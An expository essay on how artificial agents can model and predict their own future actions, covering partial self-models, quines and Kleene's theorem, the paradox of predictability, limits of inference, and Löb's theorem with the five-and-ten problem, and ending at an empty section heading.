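# Self-models in artificial agents: how a system can represent its own future actions without a complete self-description

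## What is a self-model, and what can it leave out?

A self-model is anything inside an artificial agent that the agent can use to answer questions about itself, such as what it can do, what condition it is in, or what it will do next. AI researchers have written about such models since at least the 1960s. Self-models matter most for agents that plan, because a plan usually relies on what the agent will do later, and an agent cannot in general work out all of its later behaviour in advance. The self-models used in planning therefore leave a lot out.

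Take a warehouse robot that, at two o'clock, reserves a charging slot for three o'clock. To make the reservation it must represent something about itself at three: that it will be at charger 2 with a low battery, say, and will stay for forty minutes. It does not have to simulate every turn of its wheels until then. Real scheduling software works at about this level of detail. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet-Level Battery-Health-Aware Scheduling for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describe a planner for robots that share chargers. For each session the planner settles the charger, the starting time, the duration and the battery level afterwards, and it never lets two sessions overlap on one charger. The drive to the charger enters only as two numbers, a travel time and an energy cost. The main timing rule, simplified, is

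start of charging ≥ start of previous task + length of that task + travel time.

If the task starts at 2:30 and takes 20 minutes, and the drive takes 6, the robot can reach the charger at 2:56, in time for the three o'clock slot. A similar calculation checks that the battery will last until then. Neither calculation includes which side of a shelf the robot passes. *Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions* (2025) likewise reduces a robot's charging strategy to when it charges, at which station and for how long. In Li and colleagues' system, a planner for the whole fleet holds these facts about the robots. If a robot stored the same few numbers and used them in its own planning, they would be a self-model.

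An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. An agent has a policy whether or not it knows what the policy is. Formal work, such as *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), usually writes the policy as a function π that takes the history so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ (alternating actions a and percepts e), and returns the next action. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. For example, a robot may be disposed to head for a charger whenever its battery drops below 20 percent.

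A self-description is a text, such as source code, from which one could in principle compute the agent's behaviour. A self-prediction is an agent's forecast, certain or probabilistic, of its own future actions. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use "self-prediction" in this sense in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, for agents that predict their own actions along with their incoming observations. An agent can have a self-description without a self-model, or the reverse. If a robot's source code sits on a disk that none of its planning routines ever reads, the code is not a self-model. The charging reservation is a self-model, though nobody could recover the code from it. A robot's model of its body, the "body schema" discussed in the survey *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020), differs from a model of its actions because it represents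 the robot's physical form, not which movements it will choose.

### Models, and models of models

Defining a self-model by the questions it answers goes back to Marvin Minsky's 1965 paper *Matter, Mind and Models*. Minsky proposed that an object A* is a model of an object A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer the questions about A that interest B. He thought that leaving out the observer leads to circular definitions, or to vague talk about the "essential features" a model should share with its object. On this account, a model is good if it gives mostly correct answers to the questions its user cares about. The charging reservation is a good model of the robot for a planner, but it is useless to a mechanic trying to fix a squeaking wheel.

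In a self-model, the observer and the object are the same system. Minsky then considers a man M whose model of the world, W*, includes a model of himself, M*. He can use M* to find out how tall he is. But to answer the more general question of what kind of thing he is, he has to describe M*, and for that he needs a model of his model, M**. Similarly, the robot can use its self-model to estimate how long its battery will last. To decide how far to rely on such estimates, it has to assess the self-model itself, and for that it needs some record of how past estimates have turned out.

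Minsky thought a machine could contain a model of itself without an endless series of models inside models, because the inner model can be much simpler than the machine, and the model inside that one can be empty. A robot, for example, may represent that it will be charging at three o'clock without representing that it represents this. Minsky was less satisfied with his account of how the layers fit together. Two programs can call each other as subroutines, so he doubted that "contained in" has a clear enough meaning for such models.

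A system can also have several self-models. In *The Self*, a draft chapter of a later book, Minsky (2005) argues that people switch among many models of themselves, each of which helps with some questions and gives wrong answers to others. He compares this to working out why a car will not start. A stuck key calls for a mechanical view of the car, a missing spark for an electrical one, and an empty tank for a view of fuel and combustion. An imagined citizen objects that one comprehensive model would be better, and Minsky replies that it would soon become too complex to use. His argument is practical and he offers no proof, but it fits the robot well enough, because a battery model and a model of its own punctuality can have quite different structures, and the planner may need only one of them at a time. With several models, however, the planner can also consult the wrong one. In *Consciousness*,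 another of Minsky's draft chapters, a character named Joan uses her models of herself to guess whether she can rely on herself to carry out a plan.

### Four ways to be partial

A partial self-model answers some questions about the agent and leaves others open. It can do so in at least four ways.

- It can be coarse, with less detail than the agent itself: the robot will be charging at three o'clock, by whatever route it gets there.
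- It can be conditional: if the battery falls below 20 percent, the robot will go and charge.
- It can be probabilistic: the robot has a 90 percent chance of reaching the charger on time.
- It can be delayed, a record of an earlier state: at 1:55 the robot was in aisle 6 with a pallet and 41 percent of its charge.

A self-model can be partial in several of these ways at once. A conditional model does not specify whether its condition will be met. Even a complete list of conditionals, one for every possible history, would be the robot's policy written out, and predicting what the robot will do at three would still require knowing what it will observe before then.

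A probabilistic model can be uncertain for two reasons. The robot may lack a fact, such as whether a forklift will block aisle 6. Or it may have all the relevant facts, including its own program, but not have worked out what they imply. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the second case logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, because the theory assumes a reasoner who knows every consequence of its beliefs.

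Some delay in a self-model is hard to avoid. Minsky argued in 1965 that a machine cannot fully analyse each step as it performs it, because it would never get past the first step. But he saw no logical obstacle to a machine with enough memory examining every detail of a previously recorded state. In *Self-Examination*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he argued that people also rely on records of the recent past when they say things like "yes, I know I smiled", and that trying to inspect one's present state changes it. He added that the mind probably has too little temporary memory to represent even its own memory-handling in much detail. These claims about human minds are conjectures, but the argument about machines doesn't depend on them, because analysing a step adds another step to analyse.

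Recent designs for agents built on language models have self-models that are clearly partial. In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), each agent has a short text about who it is, which begins as "I am a neutral individual." The program inserts this text into the prompt whenever the agent chooses an action, and from time to time has the language model rewrite it from the latest twenty entries in the agent's memory. The text is coarse because it is so short, and it lags behind the agent because it describes past conduct. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a more elaborate self-model, a structured record with eleven components, including the agent's goals, its estimates of its own competence, the limits of its knowledge and its uncertainty. The agent consults the record before acting and may update it afterwards only from evidence whose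 origin it can trace. The design does not treat an entry as reliable just because the language model wrote it. Both self-models mostly describe what the agent is like and what it can do, so forecasting its next action would take a further step.

### Agents inside their own world

There is reason to think that even a better-equipped robot's self-model would have to be partial, because the robot is part of the world it reasons about. An agent in this position is called an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the idea with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons and can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to influence. Agents like her have no well-defined channels for input and output, are smaller than their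 environment, can reason about themselves and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as the things around them. The warehouse robot is more like Emmy, since its processor and battery are objects in the warehouse that a falling box can damage.

An agent that is part of the world it models cannot model that world in full detail, because the part of the model that represents the agent would have to be as big as the whole agent (Demski and Garrabrant).

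The philosopher Josiah Royce worked through the same difficulty using a map in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, an essay that accompanies his Gifford Lectures. Suppose someone draws a map of England on a piece of ground in England. A rough map raises no difficulty, but an exact one must show everything on the surface of England, including itself. So it must contain a smaller map, which must contain a smaller one still, and so on without end. If the series ended with a map that had no map inside it, the map-maker would have failed to make an exact map. Royce was more interested in the infinite series than in this failure, but the failure matters more for a physical agent because its memory is finite.

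If a robot's memory has n bits and k of them hold a model of its own present state, the whole memory can be in 2ⁿ states but the model can be in only 2ᵏ. When k is smaller than n, some different states of the robot must therefore look the same in the model.

This argument rules out a copy that contains every detail at once. It does not rule out a short text from which the details follow, and a program can contain its own complete code. Size alone therefore does not show that an agent must be ignorant of its own future actions.

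### Why have a self-model at all?

Much of the standard theory of rational choice describes agents like Alexei, who doesn't need a self-model. The clearest reason the robot needs one is that the later steps of its plans depend on its own later choices.

Here, a probability is a degree of belief, from 0 for what the agent is certain will not happen to 1 for what it is certain will. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone offers the robot an extra job just before its charging slot. The robot earns 10 points for the job whether or not it stops in time to charge, but loses 30 if it misses the slot. Let p be the robot's probability that, once it has started the job, it will stop in time. The expected value of accepting is 10 − 30(1 − p). This is 7 if p is 0.9, so the robot should accept, but −2 if p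 is 0.6, so it should refuse. The two cases differ only in the robot's forecast of its own behavior.

An ideal planner could do without a separate forecast of its own actions by computing the best choice at each later point and assuming it will make that choice. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives two reasons why a real machine can't rely on this. Looking ahead through all later choices takes so much computation that an agent with limited resources must approximate. And an agent considering an improvement to itself, such as a faster processor, cannot use its present resources to compute everything it would compute with the better ones. Hibbard proposes that the agent instead learn a model of itself from its own history, relating its past actions to how well things then turned out. He denies that this is circular, because an agent with a limited history and limited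 resources will learn only an approximate model. His example is chess programs, whose playing strength rises roughly regularly with search depth, so one can estimate how strong an improved program will be before it is built, without predicting any of its moves.

A second reason for an agent to model itself is that other agents may be predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that wants accurate predictions of others must allow for the fact that they are forming beliefs about it. If another robot avoids charger 2 because it expects the first robot to be there, the first robot cannot explain this without some representation of its own behaviour. A self-model is also useful among robots that run the same software. When one of them notices that it is about to head for the nearest free charger, it has evidence that a similar robot in a similar position is about to do the same.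 An agent that leaves its own policy out of its model of the world, which Meulemans and colleagues call a decoupled agent, cannot use this evidence. How much it loses depends on the setting, and a robot alone in a warehouse with no one trying to predict it may lose nothing.

The agent may also change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) observes that a physical agent with versatile enough equipment can usually find some way to damage its own internals or reprogram itself. In its formal model, an action determines both what the agent does in the world and which policy it will follow next. The paper distinguishes a "realistic" forecast, which accounts for the change of policy, from an "ignorant" one, which does not. Suppose that at 2:15 the robot installs an update that lowers its charging threshold from 20 percent to 10. The ignorant forecast puts it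 at charger 2 at three o'clock. Under the realistic forecast, it may still be moving pallets then, with its reserved slot empty. Hibbard proves that an idealised agent will keep its current policy if it has all the computing power it needs, the world can reach it only through its observations, and it switches policy only for a strict improvement. The robot is not certain to meet any of these conditions, and perfect knowledge of its policy at two o'clock would not tell it where it will be at three.

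## Can an agent hold a complete description of itself and so know what it will do?

An agent can hold a complete description of itself, but it may still be unable to predict what it will do. The warehouse robot can store its full source code and consult it while it plans, and the code determines what the robot will do for any given observations. Working out what the code implies is much harder than storing it. Sometimes the robot may have no faster way to learn what it will do than to do it. If the robot always does something other than what it predicts, it can never have a correct prediction before it acts.

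### A program that contains its own text

It is not obvious that a program can contain its own text. Suppose a programmer wants a program to print its own text without reading its file from the disk. A print instruction followed by the program's text in quotation marks doesn't work, because the program consists of the instruction plus the quoted text and so is always longer than what it prints. Adding the missing part to the quotation makes the program longer again. Royce's exact map of England leads to the same regress.

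The way out is to use one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as the material the instruction works on. In English:

Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces the instruction again, quotation included. The same idea works in the programming language Python. Start with a template that has a gap in it:

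```
s = %r; print(s %% s)
```

Here `%r` marks the gap, which Python will fill with a piece of text in quotation marks, and `%%` will come out as a single percent sign. Next, store the template under the name `s`. Finally, tell Python to fill the gap in the template with the template itself and print the result. The whole program is one line:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

Its output is the same line, character for character. Such a program is called a quine, a name Douglas Hofstadter coined in 1979 after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The line stores a template somewhat shorter than itself and rebuilds the rest by a rule, so it doesn't have to contain a full copy of itself.

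Stephen Kleene had proved a much more general result in 1938, now known as his second recursion theorem. Write φₚ(y) for the output of program p on input y. The theorem states that for every computable function Q of two inputs there is a program p such that

φₚ(y) = Q(p, y) for every y,

where the two sides also count as equal if neither gives any output. In other words, take anything a computer can do with a program's text and an input, and some program does exactly that with its own text. If Q just returns p, the result is a quine. If Q counts the characters in p, the result is a program that reports its own length. The robot's programmer can therefore begin with "let p be the text of this program" and use p freely from then on.

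The proof uses the template trick again. Let s(f, x) be the text of a program that, given y, runs f on the pair (x, y). A program can produce this text mechanically from f and x. Let n be a program that, given (x, y), computes Q(s(x, x), y), and let p = s(n, n). Given y, p runs n on (n, y), which computes Q(s(n, n), y) = Q(p, y).

### From the text to the behaviour

Suppose the robot is at a junction, with charger 1 to the left and charger 2 to the right, and its program requires it to forecast its turn before making it. If it forecasts by running a copy of its own code on its present observations, it never gets an answer, because the code begins with the forecast. The simulated robot has to simulate another robot, which has to do the same, and none of them reaches the line that chooses a direction. On a real computer, the unfinished simulations fill the memory until the program crashes.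 Minsky similarly argued that a machine analysing its every step would never get past the first.

Kleene's theorem does not show that a program can use its own complete description to predict what it will do. If Q(p, y) means "run p on y", the theorem's equation φₚ(y) = Q(p, y) becomes φₚ(y) = φₚ(y). Every program satisfies this, and the program that the proof constructs runs forever.

A programmer can stop the regress with a counter. The robot simulates a copy whose counter is one lower, that copy does the same, and the copy at zero follows a simple rule, such as taking the nearest charger. The robot then gets a forecast and acts, but the forecast is about a robot with a lower counter, which is a slightly different program and may choose differently.

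There are limits to what the robot could learn by analysing the code without running it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Dorst gives the proof in words in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. If a general halting tester existed, someone could build a program that runs the tester on itself, then runs forever if the result is "it stops" and stops if the result is "it runs forever". Either result would be false. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, extends Turing's result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. So no general method can determine, from the text of an arbitrary control program, whether any circumstances would lead it to send the robot to charger 2.

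These theorems limit an agent less than they may seem to. They rule out a single method that works for all programs, but the robot only has to understand its own. Programmers often prove things about individual programs, especially ones designed to make such proofs easier. The theorems also concern questions with no deadline, whereas "Will the robot be at charger 2 by three o'clock?" has one. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, points out that anyone can find the state of an algorithm after a trillion steps by running it for a trillion steps. But whether it will ever do a certain thing may be unpredictable, because someone who hasn't yet seen it happen can't tell whether to keep waiting.

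The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A machine with n bits has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it receives no new input, within 2ⁿ steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. One can therefore always find out in principle whether it stops, but this is infeasible for most machines, because 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

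### The contrarian program

There is another obstacle, and it applies even to a single choice with a deadline. Suppose the programmer has a forecasting routine F. Given the text of any control program for the junction, F always returns "left" or "right" after a finite time. By Kleene's theorem, the programmer can then write a control program C that works as follows:

1. Obtain C's own text, c.
2. Compute F(c).
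3. If F(c) is "left", turn right. If F(c) is "right", turn left.

F is wrong about C, whichever answer it returns. The argument does not depend on how F works, so a better routine would also be wrong, but about a different program. F can avoid the error only by answering "don't know" or by giving no answer. If F gives no answer, C waits at the junction forever. This happens if F simulates C in full, because C begins by calling F.

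The trouble comes from step 3. With two options, there are four ways in which the robot's turn can depend on a prediction it receives:

| The robot's response | Predictions that would be correct |
|---|---|
| Turns left whatever the prediction | "left" |
| Turns right whatever the prediction | "right" |
| Turns the way the prediction says | "left" and "right" |
| Turns the other way | none |

So a predictor can tell a robot something true about what it will do unless the robot defies the prediction. According to Dorst, if a device built to defy predictions receives a prediction of its output as input and does not malfunction, the prediction cannot be correct. If the device never receives the prediction, or if it malfunctions, the prediction can be correct.

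For example, an engineer who runs F on c and sees "left" can infer that the robot will turn right. She can write this down and be correct, as long as the robot does not use her note as the prediction it defies. A forecast can also be correct if it is stored in a log that the control program never reads. Most robots have no reason to defy a forecast. A robot that has reserved charger 2 and forecasts that it will go there will usually go there partly because of the forecast. Even for a contrarian robot, a forecast may be correct if it is a probability, as a later section explains. But an agent that looks for proofs about its own choice can run into trouble even if it isn't contrarian, because of Löb's theorem, which the next section discusses.

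### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers arrived at the contrarian through a thought experiment about physics. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the state of every particle, and can therefore calculate the whole future. Suppose this intelligence has to tell a device which of its two lamps, red or green, will light, and the device is built to light the other one. The prediction seems certain to be right, because the intelligence can calculate the whole future, but it also seems certain to be wrong, because the device will do the opposite. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

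Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in classical physics, a predicting machine cannot fully predict its own future, because it is a physical system. Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that if a forecast of a person's choice depends on the exact state of her brain, she would not be right to accept it in advance, because believing it would change that state.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, added a proof about inference. He imagines a chooser who gains more from surprising the predictor than from taking the best option, has all the predictor's information, and has time to work out what follows from it before choosing. If turning left is worth 6 points and turning right 2, a bonus of more than 4 for surprise makes defying either prediction worthwhile. If the predictor's information implied that the chooser would turn left, the chooser could derive this too and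 would turn right. So the information either implies something false or implies nothing about the choice. The argument doesn't require anyone to announce a prediction, because the chooser can derive it. Scriven considered this more serious than the familiar fact that announcing a prediction can defeat it, because a prediction kept secret is still a prediction, whereas here the prediction can't be made at all.

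In 1966 David Lewis and J. S. Richardson replied that Scriven had taken computing time for granted. The predictor has to calculate what the chooser will do, and the chooser has to calculate what the predictor will conclude, so each calculation includes the other. A predictor with enough time can correctly predict a given chooser, and a chooser with enough time can avoid being correctly predicted by a given predictor. Scriven's proof requires both to have enough time together, which may not be possible.

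This seems a good reply to the version in which the chooser reconstructs the prediction, but it does not help a predictor that has to hand its prediction over. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, notes that such a predictor can have any amount of time and computing power, because the device acts after receiving the prediction. The contrarian robot is such a device, since it does not turn until F has produced its prediction.

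A distinction that Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers drew in 2010 clears up much of the puzzlement. A deterministic universe has external predictability if an observer outside it could calculate everything that happens in it from its initial state and laws. It has embedded predictability if some part of the universe can do this. A prediction made inside the universe is itself a physical event, so the initial state and laws determine it too.

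Let P be the prediction made inside the universe and A the action. The laws already fix the values of both, so requiring that P = A adds a third equation for two unknowns, and there may be no solution. There is none for the contrarian, because its action is A = not-P. The outside observer's prediction is a further unknown, P*. Nothing in the universe depends on P*, so it can equal A whatever A turns out to be. A robot predicting its own turn is always inside the universe. The engineer is inside it too, but her prediction can be treated as an outside observer's if nothing she writes reaches the robot.

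Ismael goes further and asks why a predictor inside a deterministic world could not have the knowledge Laplace described. She gives two reasons. First, only the total state of the world fixes the future, so the predictor would have to know every fact and also know that there are no others. Otherwise, something it has not counted could still arrive and change the outcome. Relativity adds a further difficulty. Since no influence travels faster than light, some events that help fix what happens here tomorrow cannot have affected this place today. Second, even a predictor with no missing information would face what she calls interference, because its prediction is one of the causes of the event it predicts.

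Interference can also make a prediction correct. In Ismael's example, an oracle asked whether the answer it is about to display is "no" cannot answer correctly. If it is instead asked what answer it is about to display, any answer it gives will be correct. She argues that decisions resemble the second case because people settle what they decide by deciding it, though they can still be wrong about what they will do.

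The first part of Ismael's answer matters for Laplace's intelligence, but I would not expect it to matter much for the robot.

A turn at a junction depends on the program and a few facts about the warehouse, all of which a forecaster can know. Dorst similarly argues that imprecise measurement doesn't explain the paradox. One could easily build a device that lights the green lamp whenever a lever is anywhere within a certain range. Small errors about the lever's position would not prevent anyone from predicting whether the lamp lights, so F fails only because of interference.

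Syrakos thinks there was never a paradox. In his main example, a row of five dominoes is about to fall, and a predictor has to put a heavy block in one of two slots. In the first slot the block props up the last domino, and in the second it lets the domino fall. The predictor must use the first slot to predict that the domino will fall and the second to predict that it will stay up. The task therefore amounts to placing the block so that the domino falls while the block props it up, or stays up with nothing supporting it. Syrakos compares this to choosing xₚ so that x = 1 + xₚ and xₚ = x, which is impossible but doesn't show that arithmetic is unpredictable.

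He then puts a computer in charge of the block and has it simulate the whole room, itself included. The simulation runs until the computer's own arm is about to move the block. To continue, the computer needs the arm's choice of slot, but that choice depends on the final prediction, which it hasn't made yet. If it predicts that the domino will fall, the simulation shows the domino staying up. Changing the prediction reverses the result, so the computer alternates between the two predictions for as long as it keeps trying.

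Syrakos is right that none of this counts against determinism. As he says, it is obvious that nobody can predict correctly while acting to disprove the prediction. The contrarian is an extreme case, but any agent that plans uses forecasts of its own conduct to decide what to do, so its forecasts routinely affect its conduct. A less extreme agent can also have no correct forecast, and its designer may not notice.

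### Limits of logic, of time and of memory

A faster processor or a larger disk would not help F with the contrarian, because the limit is logical. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, generalises this limit to any physical device that observes, predicts or remembers. Let u stand for a complete history of the universe. The device has a setup X(u), such as its programming, and a conclusion Y(u), which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Both depend on u because the device is part of the universe. The device can infer a quantity if, for each question of the form "does the quantity equal K?", some setup guarantees a correct conclusion.

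Now let the quantity be −Y(u), the opposite of the device's own conclusion, and ask whether it equals 1. The correct answer is yes exactly when the device concludes no, that is, when Y(u) = −1. A suitable setup would have to guarantee that Y(u) = −Y(u), which is impossible because Y(u) is either 1 or −1. So for every device there is something it cannot infer. Wolpert's results do not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or any particular laws of physics, and they would hold even for a device more powerful than any computer.

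*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) applies the same framework to pairs of devices. Roughly, one device "strongly infers" another if, for any setup of the other, it can both ensure that the other has that setup and answer questions about the other's conclusion. The paper proves that no two devices can strongly infer each other, so two robots in one warehouse could not both have this ability with respect to each other.

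Time limits affect cooperative agents too. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, considers programs called deciders, which answer yes or no to a problem. Each decider has a number and must answer within a time limit that depends on the lengths of its number and of the problem. If it gives no answer, that counts as no. Suppose a general method could report, within the same limit, what any decider will answer to any problem. Then there could be a contrarian decider g that, given a number k, uses the method to find out what decider k answers when given k, and gives the opposite answer. Given its own number, g would have to answer the opposite of what it answers. So no such method exists, and any general method for predicting deciders' answers must sometimes take longer than the deciders do.

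The words "general" and "sometimes" limit what the proof establishes. Lloyd goes further when he concludes that a decider cannot know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating the whole process of making it, a passage that *Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes in full. If a robot's program spends an hour on arithmetic, throws the result away and turns left, a short look at the code is enough to predict the turn. But the robot has no guarantee that such a shortcut will be available when it needs one. Lloyd also allows for methods that make mistakes. Any given method must sometimes fail, but better and better methods can fail less and less often, so approximate forecasts can still be useful.

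Ismael objects that computing time has nothing to do with why people cannot predict their own decisions, because someone who could quickly simulate her decision could use the result to decide otherwise. Lloyd was trying to explain why people feel free, and this is a fair criticism of his explanation. It matters less for a robot that doesn't tend to defy its forecasts. Such a robot still has to predict where it will be in time to reserve a charger, so a correct forecast that takes too long to compute is useless to it.

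A robot does not have enough memory to store a full copy of its present state alongside anything else, and Syrakos points out that the same limit applies to bit-by-bit forecasts of its future state. Adding more memory does not help, because the description would have to include the new memory too.

Syrakos concludes that exact self-prediction is impossible for any computer that isn't idle. One of his arguments is that a computer running its forecast at double speed would at time t hold its state at 2t, which would contain its state at 4t, and so on, so a finite memory would hold an infinite future. This seems to go too far, because the present state of any isolated deterministic computer already fixes all its later states. For example, suppose a clock has a second display that always shows the time an hour ahead. That display and a simple rule are enough to work out what both displays will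 show in an hour. This works because the clock's behaviour is so regular, whereas a robot that responds to forklifts and falling boxes behaves much less regularly.

A coarse self-model eases the limits of time and memory. The prediction "at a charger by three" takes a few bits to store, and the robot may be able to derive it from its battery level and the distance without working out which way it will turn. The limit of logic remains, because a program can act contrary to the prediction "at a charger by three" as easily as to the prediction "left".

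## What goes wrong when an agent can prove things about its own choice?

An agent that can prove things about its own choice may reject its best option because it has proved that the option leads to a bad result, and the proof may be valid. In the standard example, the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about how much money it gets. It knows its own source code and the code of its small world. Unlike the contrarian robot, it does not tend to defy forecasts.

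Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple agent for this problem. Let A be the amount the agent takes and U the amount it receives. The world's program sets U equal to A. The agent's program has three steps:

1. Spend a long, fixed time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the five.
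3. Otherwise, take the ten.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though it does so only if it has proved that the five is better.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, in which one can also state facts about programs and about what the system itself can prove. Let □P mean "the system can prove P". In symbols, Löb's theorem is

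□(□P → P) → □P.

In words, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.

It would be natural to expect a reliable system to prove □P → P for every statement P, since this only says that a proof of P would be correct. Löb's theorem implies that it can do so only for the statements it can prove anyway. Take P to be "2 + 2 = 5". Since P is false, □P → P amounts to "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable". If the system could prove even that much about its own reliability, it could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. (A later section covers what this means for an agent that wants to trust its successor.)

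The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quine does. Suppose the system proves □P → P, and let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P".

1. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. From these two facts it can derive P. So □L → □P.
2. Combining this with □P → P gives □L → P.
3. But □L → P is just what L states, so the system has now proved L.
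4. Having proved L, the system can prove □L, and from step 2 it gets P.

### The spurious proof

Let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The agent should not believe the second half.

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so the agent takes the five.
3. The world pays what the agent takes, so U = 5, and the first half of P is true.
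4. Since A = 5, the statement "A = 10" is false. In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true.
5. Both halves of P are true. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the two programs, which the agent knows, so the formal system can prove □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
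8. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

The agent's search has a time limit, so "provable" here means provable within that limit. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (LaVictoire, 2015) notes that a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of bounded length, and that results like this one carry over when the bound is large enough.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent takes the five and gets five dollars. The system can also prove "if A = 10 then U = 10" directly from the world's program. This doesn't contradict "if A = 10 then U = 0", because both are true as long as A is not 10.

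The mistake is in how the agent uses P. The if-then in step 4 is a material conditional, whose truth depends only on whether its two parts are true. To choose well, the agent needs a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if it took the ten. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) points out that the conditional about the ten is true by a kind of accident, unrelated to what happens to agents that take the ten. *Spurious Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2022) uses its title phrase for low evaluations of an action that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling. Experience won't correct the error, since the agent never takes the ten and so never sees what would result.

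The problem arises when an agent compares actions. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) considers an agent that chooses between five and ten dollars by looking only for an action that provably reaches a fixed goal, such as at least seven dollars. If this agent proved "if A = 5 then U ≥ 7", it would take the five dollars and make the statement false. A sound system, meaning one that proves only truths, can't prove such a statement. The agent relies only on a conditional about the action it actually takes, and that conditional is true only if the action reaches the goal. But someone has to choose the goal, and with a goal of three dollars, the agent might take the five.

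### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair that became known as "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev (2011) describes it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether the system proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately.

This rule, which applies the contrarian program's strategy to the agent's own prover, blocks the spurious proof. If the system proved "if A = 10 then U = 0", it could combine this with "if A = 10 then U = 10" to prove that the agent won't take the ten. The agent would then take the ten, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So a sound system never proves the spurious statement, and the agent takes the ten because it is worth more.

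The rule requires the agent to know whether a proof exists anywhere among infinitely many, so Slepnev gives it an oracle, an idealised device that answers such questions. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, describes a version that doesn't need one. Suppose the genuine proofs about the two bills have length at most L. If a spurious proof of that length existed too, joining it to the genuine one would give a proof, only slightly longer than 2L, that the agent won't take the ten. So the agent only needs to check proofs up to slightly more than 2L before it does anything else. However, the designer has to know L. A reader objected that raising the limit changes the agent's program, which might in turn change L, and Nesov agreed.

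Benson-Tilsen objects instead that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. Yet Benson-Tilsen proves that one class of agents has no alternative to it. For each action, these agents go through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove would follow from that action. Suppose such an agent tries 5 first for taking the five and 0 first for taking the ten. If it were provable that the agent won't take the ten, any payoff would provably follow from taking it, so the agent would record 0 for the ten and take the five. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that the agent won't take the ten, and it takes the five.

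If the agent instead considers the highest possible payoff first for every action, a proof that it won't take the ten would make the ten appear to have that payoff. The agent would then take the ten, making the proof's conclusion false. This is another form of playing chicken, and Benson-Tilsen shows that no other order guarantees the best result in every world the model allows.

### Shorter proofs and hidden code

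Another idea is for the agent to look at short proofs first and stop early. This works in the five-and-ten problem because the genuine proofs are very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from a separate program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. The program supplies only valid proofs, but it searches for one showing that the worse action is best. By Löb's theorem it finds one, and the agent takes the worse action. Checking proofs for validity therefore doesn't protect the agent. Slepnev adds that this can happen even if nobody designs the search badly on purpose. If the world does a long calculation before paying out the ten dollars, the genuine proof must follow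 the whole calculation. The spurious proof can skip it, because it depends on the agent never getting that far. An agent that starts with the shortest proofs may then find the spurious one first. In the 2011 post, Slepnev also objects to limits on proof length in general, because nothing in the world's program determines what the limit should be.

One could also hide the agent's code from its prover. A comment on the 2011 post suggests replacing the agent with a program that behaves identically but that the formal system can't analyse. The prover could then work out what each action leads to without working out which action the agent will take. The same comment objects that someone must first find every place in the world where the agent's program runs, and anyone who can do that has already worked out how the world depends on the agent.

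Benson-Tilsen considers a simpler form of separation, in which the agent works out what the world would pay any program that took the ten. This gives the right answer for the two bills. But these agents were also meant to recognise copies of themselves by logic, such as other robots with the same software, and this approach gives up that ability.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

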